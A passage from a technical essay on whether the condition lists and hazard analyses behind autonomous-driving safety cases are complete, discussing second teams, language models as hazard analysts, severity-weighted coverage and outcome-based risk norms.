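In *PHAs at Identical Plants*, Schmidt and Herbig (2019) found much less agreement about the hazards themselves. They compared HAZOP studies of two chemical processes, each operated at several sites. Hazards were just as likely to be recognised by only one site as by every site. Nominally identical sites differ a little, so some hazards may have existed at only one of them. The teams also differed in method and in how they judged likelihood and consequences. Schmidt and Herbig conclude that HAZOP is not objective, and that its strength is the discipline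 it imposes on a team.

Their result doesn't determine how many hazards all the sites missed. Suppose there were three sites and every hazard was equally easy to spot. If each site recognised about 63% of hazards, those recognised by only one site would be as common as those recognised by all three, and all three would have missed only 5%. But the two kinds would also be equally common if each site had a 95% chance of recognising each hazard in an easy 22% and a 10% chance of recognising each of the rest. The three sites together would then have missed 57%.

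The two chemical studies are compatible because separate teams can agree on the main ways a plant might kill people while disagreeing about lesser or less obvious hazards. For an attribute list, the main doubt is whether it includes the less obvious conditions.

### Published prompt lists

A company that can't afford a second team can use a published list that draws on other people's experience. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides a taxonomy for describing an operational design domain (ODD), divided into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. UL 4600 has long lists of hazards and pitfalls for safety case writers to consider.

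Such lists can include lessons from accidents that nobody on a particular team has heard of. Some of the ASSURANCE teams used national checklists of this kind, which Markert and colleagues describe as based on experience from past accidents and studies. Bloomfield and colleagues think it is generally hard to show that a qualitative hazard analysis is complete, but they still want developers to show that they have used all reasonable means. Developers would find it difficult to show this if they had ignored a published list. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that existing checklists may need adapting for autonomous systems, which have no operator to step in when something goes wrong.

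The drawback is that teams using the same prompt list become more alike. In the earlier example of 60 easy hazards and 40 hard ones, a standard might name 20 of the hard ones. If both teams read it, each has a 90% chance of finding each of those 20 as well. The number of hazards that both teams miss then falls from 33 to 17, while the formula's estimate of that number falls from about two to about one. The lists are much better, but nobody could tell from their overlap that 17 hazards are still missing.

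Companies can reduce this problem by having both teams draw up their lists before they open the standard. Each team can then compare its list with the standard and add any relevant entries it missed. The share of relevant entries it had already found is a further test of the team, though a fairly easy one, since trained engineers will remember much of the standard.

A published list also can't settle the list premise the way the Highway Code settles which road signs exist, because the committee behind an ODD taxonomy doesn't determine which conditions cause a camera-based detector to make errors. If developers claim that their data are complete with respect to ISO 34503, reviewers can see that the developers didn't choose the list to suit the data, but reviewers still need a reason to believe that the list includes everything that affects this particular detector.

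### Language models as a second team

The main practical objection to a second list is the work it takes, but a language model can produce one in minutes, so a company could even ask for ten. How much these lists help depends on the quality of their entries and on whether the model omits the same attributes as the team.

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine models, including GPT-5.5, analyse hazards, using 3,000 cases from car-industry projects. All the cases concern one malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that nobody asked for. The models read a description of each driving scenario and wrote down the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. A separate model graded their answers against those of certified safety engineers. Most of the models named the people at risk almost perfectly, but none scored above 0.20 out of 1 for linking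 the event to its causes and setting.

The models often left out bends in the road, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic, which are typical entries on an attribute list. But Wu and colleagues had supplied the scenarios, so their test doesn't measure how many hazards a model would miss if it had no scenario to work from. The models also graded risk poorly. The best macro-F1 score, which weights each risk level equally, was 0.261. Newer models may do better.

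Invalid entries also distort capture–recapture estimates unless someone removes them. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a study by Qi and colleagues in which only 19% to 37% of the HAZOP scenarios from four language models made sense. Suppose a team lists 40 real hazards and a model lists 100 entries, of which 30 are real and 24 are also on the team's list. The raw lists give an estimated total of 40 × 100 ÷ 24, or about 167. Without the 70 invalid entries, the estimate is 50.

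Models also describe the same hazard in different words. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares safety analyses by several models. When the tool compared labels, it reported total disagreement if the models had only used different names for the same component. Counting shared words worked better, but for most kinds of entry it still gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than comparing meanings. If two lists of 40 hazards share 36, the estimated total is 44, but it rises to 100 if the matching method finds only 16 of those pairs.

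Invalid entries and missed matches make the estimate too high and shared blind spots make it too low, but there's no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

The more basic question is whether models fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry test. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Even among pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs contained the same geometry error.

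Voting still reduced failures: a single program failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. Hazard lists should benefit from extra contributors even more easily, because a company can keep every valid hazard that anyone finds, without needing a majority. Correlated blind spots reduce the number of new hazards each extra list adds and make the estimate of what remains unreliable. Asking several models for hazards can therefore be worthwhile even though their agreement is not good evidence that the list is complete.

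An experiment by Tetteh and colleagues gives an example of a shared omission. They had derived eight principles for governing AI safety-analysis tools, such as keeping an audit log, and then had their own tool analyse itself. With a strong pair of models, the analysis included all eight principles. With a weaker pair, it included only three, so both weaker models had left out the other five, even though the tool's instructions encoded the principles. The researchers detected the principles by matching words, so they may have missed some that the models paraphrased.

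Whether a language model can add independence to a human team is less clear. It has learned from far more accident reports, standards and published hazard analyses than any engineer could read, so it will probably suggest hazards that a small team hasn't considered. But the team learned from much the same literature. Like a very long prompt list, the model is more likely to suggest a documented hazard than an undocumented one.

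The order of work matters here too. Siddique argues that engineers who start from an AI's analysis tend to adopt its categories and doubt any hazard it doesn't mention. He or she also estimates that they spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking its entries, which leaves little time to look for others. These arguments are theoretical and draw on research into automation bias, and the percentages are not measurements. To reduce these problems, people and the AI can work separately and then combine their results, or people can finish a list and then ask the AI for gaps. The second approach may find just as many hazards, but because the AI has read the people's list, the company can't learn anything from the overlap between the two.

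Companies can also choose a second team for its differences from the first. Knight and Leveson doubt that developers can rely on chance to make programs diverse. They note that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them. A company can do the same for an attribute list by working out what the first team's members have in common, such as their training, employer and favourite standard, and finding people who don't share it. As in the earlier probability example, if these people find no missing attributes, that is much stronger evidence than the same result from people with nearly the same blind spots.

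For the stop-sign detector, those people might be the crew that replaces damaged signs, who know which signs drivers complain they can't see. Their list would probably have little in common with the engineers' six attributes, so the formula would give a very high total. The engineers would have good reason to distrust it, but they should still collect images for any new attribute on the crew's list that could plausibly affect the detector.

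## Weighting coverage by the severity of harm

Even after several teams have searched for missing attributes, a list will probably still have gaps. A developer can accept this and argue that a list need not be complete if whatever it omits can do little harm. Plain coverage can't support that argument because it counts every cell equally. Weighted coverage instead gives each cell a weight:

weight = severity × exposure

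Severity is how bad the harm would be if the system failed in those conditions, and exposure is how often the system meets them. Then:

weighted coverage = (summed weight of covered cells) ÷ (summed weight of all required cells)

Suppose engineers sort stop signs by what the car might hit if it missed one, using invented figures.

| What the car might hit | Severity | Signs met per 1,000 km | Weight | Covered? |
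|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A slow car on a residential street | 1 | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| A faster car on a main road | 2 | 15 | 30 | Yes |
| A lorry on a fast rural road | 3 | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| A train at a level crossing | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | No |

The data cover three of the four cells, so plain coverage is 75%. Weighted coverage is 99%, because the covered cells have 99 of the 100 units of weight.

Suppose that one in 20 signs on residential streets has red brick behind it, and that the data contain no such signs. The first cell then splits into two, one weighing 57 that the data cover and one weighing 3 that they don't. The true figure is (57 + 30 + 9) ÷ 100, or 96%. The engineers will still report 99%, because their calculation gives no weight to a factor they haven't listed. They can't show that their omissions are harmless without knowing what they omitted.

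An error of three points can matter more than it sounds, because the weights leave out how likely the detector is to fail. If the detector misses half the signs in front of brick and 2% of all the others, brick contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 units of expected harm, and everything else contributes 97 × 0.02 = 1.94. Brick then causes 44% of the expected harm with only 3% of the weight. High failure rates are quite likely for unlisted factors, since nobody has deliberately collected data on them.

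Exposure weights can also hide rare, severe cases that are on the list. Missing a sign at a level crossing is ten times as bad as missing one on a residential street, but engineers can leave the level-crossing cell empty and still report 99% coverage. A fleet that drives 10 million km a year would pass about 1,000 level-crossing signs. Engineers can avoid this gap by requiring data for every cell above a certain severity, however rare it is.

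The argument from low harm works best when something limits the severity of harm regardless of the cause. A delivery robot that weighs 20 kg and can't exceed walking pace will seldom injure anyone badly, whether or not its developers anticipated the condition that made it fail. The argument is weaker for a car on a public road, which has no such limit.

### Weights in published tests

Much of the recent work applies weights to the results of perception tests, not to cells in a data set. Standard scores treat a missed pedestrian in front of the car and a missed vehicle driving away 50 metres behind it as equal errors. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, instead weight each object by its criticality times its severity. Criticality is how necessary it is to detect the object in order to avoid danger. For a vehicle that will collide with the car in t seconds, it is

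1 ÷ (1 + e^(3(t − 2.5)))

which is close to 1 at one second and close to 0 at four. A pedestrian within four seconds' walk of the car gets the full value of 1, because people on foot can change direction abruptly. The severity values come from statistical models of injuries in past accidents.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested their safety score on 159 scenarios that end in a collision, using sensor models whose errors they could control. The usual F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, averaged 0.974 out of 1, while the safety score for objects averaged 0.697. In one scenario, the sensors missed a car approaching from the left. As it came closer, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, but F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

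A score that counts all errors equally can hide the one that matters most. But weighting errors by the severity of harm requires the true position and speed of every road user, so, like other kinds of error analysis, it is limited to the conditions in labelled test scenes.

Other schemes differ in which errors they emphasise. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) focuses on pedestrians and other vulnerable road users because their movements are uncertain. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also covers false detections, such as a phantom object that appeared about 20 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds. A scheme that weighted only missed objects would ignore that error. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares its metric with collision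 rates in simulated driving. This check is useful because a weight is only a prediction about harm.

*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) uses weights to decide which images engineers should examine first. Hüger asked the language model GPT-5.5 for conditions that make pedestrians hard to detect, then kept six that simple software could recognise. This step excluded one of the model's suggestions, pedestrians at crossings. The weights reflect severity, exposure, difficulty and the risk that good average results will make people trust the system too much. Occlusion by a vehicle has the highest weight (0.23) and motion blur the lowest (0.05). An image's score is the sum of the weights of its conditions.

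Hüger picked the 200 highest-scoring images from a set of 1,000 street images. Of these, 98.5% had both a listed condition and a pedestrian that the detector missed, compared with 34.0% of 200 random images. Most of this gap comes from how Hüger defined the measure. Only 366 of the 1,000 images had any listed condition, so a random sample could be expected to reach about 37% at most. The detector also missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random sample. Picking any 200 images with a listed condition, without weights, would probably have given about 90%.

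Hüger's weights also show how exposure can make the argument circular again. Glare and blur got lower weights because they were less frequent in the 1,000 images. But the frequency of glare in a data set depends on what people chose to record, so a shortage of glare images lowered the weight of glare and made the shortage seem less serious. The weighted selection included none of the three images with glare, whereas a simple set of hand-written rules picked all three. Hüger also applied the frequency rule inconsistently, since night got the second-highest weight even though only two images showed it. The protocol does require engineers to state which conditions have too little data, and Hüger lists night and glare.

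Weights make even less difference when they apply to one variable at a time. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2026), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe encounters with pedestrians and cyclists by five variables, such as the car's speed and the angle of approach, with 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 possible values. Their index is a weighted average of the share of values tested for each variable. Their 1,024 simulated scenarios included every value, so the index is 100% whatever the weights. Nine well-chosen scenarios would also have scored 100%. But the values can be combined in 15,120 ways, and 1,024 scenarios can cover at most 7% of them. When Chandra Shekar and Arab counted only the combinations they had identified as critical, coverage was 87%.

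Stefani and colleagues suggest, for VerticalCAS, making bins finer where a variable matters more, but this also helps only with variables already on the list.

Exposure varies with the driver as well as the road. De Gelder and colleagues estimated it from the trips of experienced human drivers, but *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that it depends on the driving system. A car that slows down near parked vans, for example, will face fewer emergencies than a driver who doesn't.

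### Listing outcomes instead of causes

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes that developers of automated cars start from the ways a car can hurt someone, because outcomes are easier to list in full than causes.

Under ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of car electronics, engineers list malfunctions and the situations in which each could cause harm, then write safety goals to prevent that harm. Warg and colleagues object that an automated car can meet a virtually infinite number of situations unless its operational design domain (ODD) is very limited, and that the car's own decisions affect which situations it meets. A car that plans its driving to avoid uncomfortable braking will rarely need to brake hard, so an analysis that takes the need for hard braking as given could become circular.

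The risk norm starts with consequence classes, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and sets a maximum frequency for each. There can also be classes for events that injure nobody, such as a near miss that makes a cyclist swerve. Engineers then sort every possible incident into types, estimate how often each type leads to each consequence, and give each type its own frequency limit. These limits have to satisfy

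Σₖ f(j, k) < F(j) for every consequence class j

where F(j) is the frequency that the norm allows for class j, and f(j, k) is the part of it that comes from incident type k.

For example, Warg and colleagues define one type as a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h. They suppose that 70% of these collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. If the developers allow eight such collisions per million hours (an invented figure), they should expect 5.6 light injuries and 2.4 moderate ones. If the norm allows only two moderate injuries per million hours, the developers have to allow fewer than 6.7 of these collisions, and fewer still because injuries from faster collisions count toward the same limit. The safety goal is to keep slow collisions with pedestrians and cyclists below that frequency, whatever causes them.

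Each class has its own limit, so a low rate of light injuries can't offset a high rate of deaths, as it could in a single weighted score. Engineers can take the shares of light and moderate injuries from accident statistics, which is safer than relying on opinion, given how far the two defence contractors disagreed about severity.

Warg and colleagues claim that engineers can make the safety goals complete by definition, by choosing incident types so that every theoretically possible incident belongs to one of them. This is far more credible than the same claim about attributes, because every collision has an impact speed and engineers can divide a range of speeds without gaps. In one illustration, Warg and colleagues define the faster collisions as those between 10 and 70 km/h, which leaves out a collision at 80 km/h. But a reader can see that gap in the ranges and close it, whereas a list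 of rain, fog and glare gives no sign that brick walls are missing. The norm already includes the crash that follows when a detector misses a sign in front of brick.

Warg and colleagues acknowledge that accidents the car causes between other road users are harder to classify, and they assume for now that engineers can treat a pile-up as several two-party collisions. Impact speed also fails to capture some harm, such as when the Cruise car hit a pedestrian and then dragged her.

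Totals also don't show who gets hurt. Warg and colleagues say that a low overall death rate would hardly be acceptable if all the victims were children because the car was worse at avoiding them. Koopman and Widen (2024) similarly warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that risk can shift from some people to others even if it falls overall. Developers could set a separate limit for children, but they would then need a list of the groups that deserve one.

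### Obstacles without names

Engineers can also describe obstacles by size instead of type, which avoids an open-ended list. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, did this for an automated shunting locomotive in a simulated rail yard in Munich. They argue that tests with specific obstacles are easy to understand but incomplete, so they used cubes instead. The smallest cubes had edges of 0.5 metres, which they took as the size of the smallest object a train must recognise, and the largest had edges of 3 metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon.

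The tests covered eight variations of the route and obstacle position, each run once with each of six sizes of cube and once with no cube, for 56 runs. The locomotive's lidar software detected cubes smaller than 2 metres but, with its default settings, missed larger ones. Engineers listing difficult obstacles would probably have concentrated on small ones, so testing the whole range was worthwhile. The runs also exposed a map so coarse that the locomotive stopped for objects on a neighbouring track. In another run, the locomotive drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

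Engineers can cover a range of obstacle sizes without gaps, as they can with impact speeds. However, the cubes still describe conditions the locomotive might meet, not outcomes. Lidar detection depends on an obstacle's shape and surface as well as its size, and all the tests assumed clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. A person lying across the rails would be lower than the smallest cube.

Schäfer and Cichon suggest that a safety argument with generic volumes could avoid the completeness problem when developers apply for approval. As with a leftover class, this works only if the system responds to all real obstacles in the same way, so it does not work for a detector that has to distinguish stop signs from everything else.

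### Showing that the limits are met

A closed list of outcomes specifies what developers have to prove, and the proof can be very demanding. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, use a norm that allows one collision with a pedestrian at under 10 km/h per 100,000 hours. The limit becomes ten times stricter with each further 10 km/h of impact speed, up to one collision per billion hours at more than 40 km/h. They also assume that a car on a 50 km/h urban road encounters a pedestrian in the road once every 1,000 hours. The share of those encounters that may end in an impact at more than 40 km/h is therefore

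1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = one in a million

For an impact at under 10 km/h, the share is one in 100.

Expressing the limit per encounter makes it easier to test. By the zero-failure rule, developers would have to drive about three billion hours without such a collision to confirm the strictest limit directly, but they could confirm it with three million simulated encounters without one. That works only if the simulated pedestrians are as hard to detect as real ones. Suppose a factor missing from both the attribute list and the simulator makes the car hit one in 10,000 real pedestrians at more than 40 km/h. All three million simulated encounters could end safely even though the real collision rate was 100 times the limit.

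Krook and colleagues prove mathematically that a car will meet its safety requirement if its sensors, planning software and brakes meet their own specifications and the surroundings match the model. They then allow each of these assumptions to fail at a certain rate, so that the combined failures stay within the norm. The resulting limit on camera system failures covers all causes, including unlisted ones, but the proof can't establish that the real camera system stays within that limit.

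Developers can also test a car in separate categories of scenario and combine the results, weighted by how often each category occurs in traffic. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes such methods. A closed list of accidents doesn't supply the relevant categories for a complete risk assessment, and the paper concludes that identifying them needs more research.

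In *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025) make this dependence explicit. They build a safety argument on the risk norm, and one goal of the argument is to show that the norm includes every kind of loss event that applies in the ODD. They can close that list with a category for "other" loss events, because the kinds of loss don't depend on how the car works. This category is more useful than adding "any other object" to an attribute list, because developers can set a frequency limit for "other" losses and count an unforeseen kind of accident against it without predicting it.

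The argument has a separate goal for showing that the car stays within the limits. For this goal, Gyllenhammar and colleagues assume that developers have properly considered all "statistically relevant adverse events", and that their models of the car's surroundings are correct and reliable. The second assumption relies on the list premise. If the models omit the effect of brick walls on the detector, developers will underestimate how often the car causes collisions at junctions, even though the norm includes those collisions. Gyllenhammar and colleagues say that covering all loss events and obtaining reliable estimates from perception systems both need more research. They also want developers to keep collecting operational data that could confirm or refute the models.

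The norm can still reduce the harm from unlisted factors if it makes a car drive more cautiously. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that adjusts its driving to stay within several injury limits at once. In its simulated case study, a pedestrian steps into the road while another vehicle follows close behind, so braking hard to protect the pedestrian could cause a rear-end collision. By the same principle, a car could slow down at every junction on its map, whether or not it had detected a stop sign. If it missed a sign and hit another vehicle, it would then do so at a lower speed, whatever had caused the miss. But to claim that such collisions stay below a stated frequency, its developers would still need evidence of how often it misses signs, including for reasons they haven't thought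 of.
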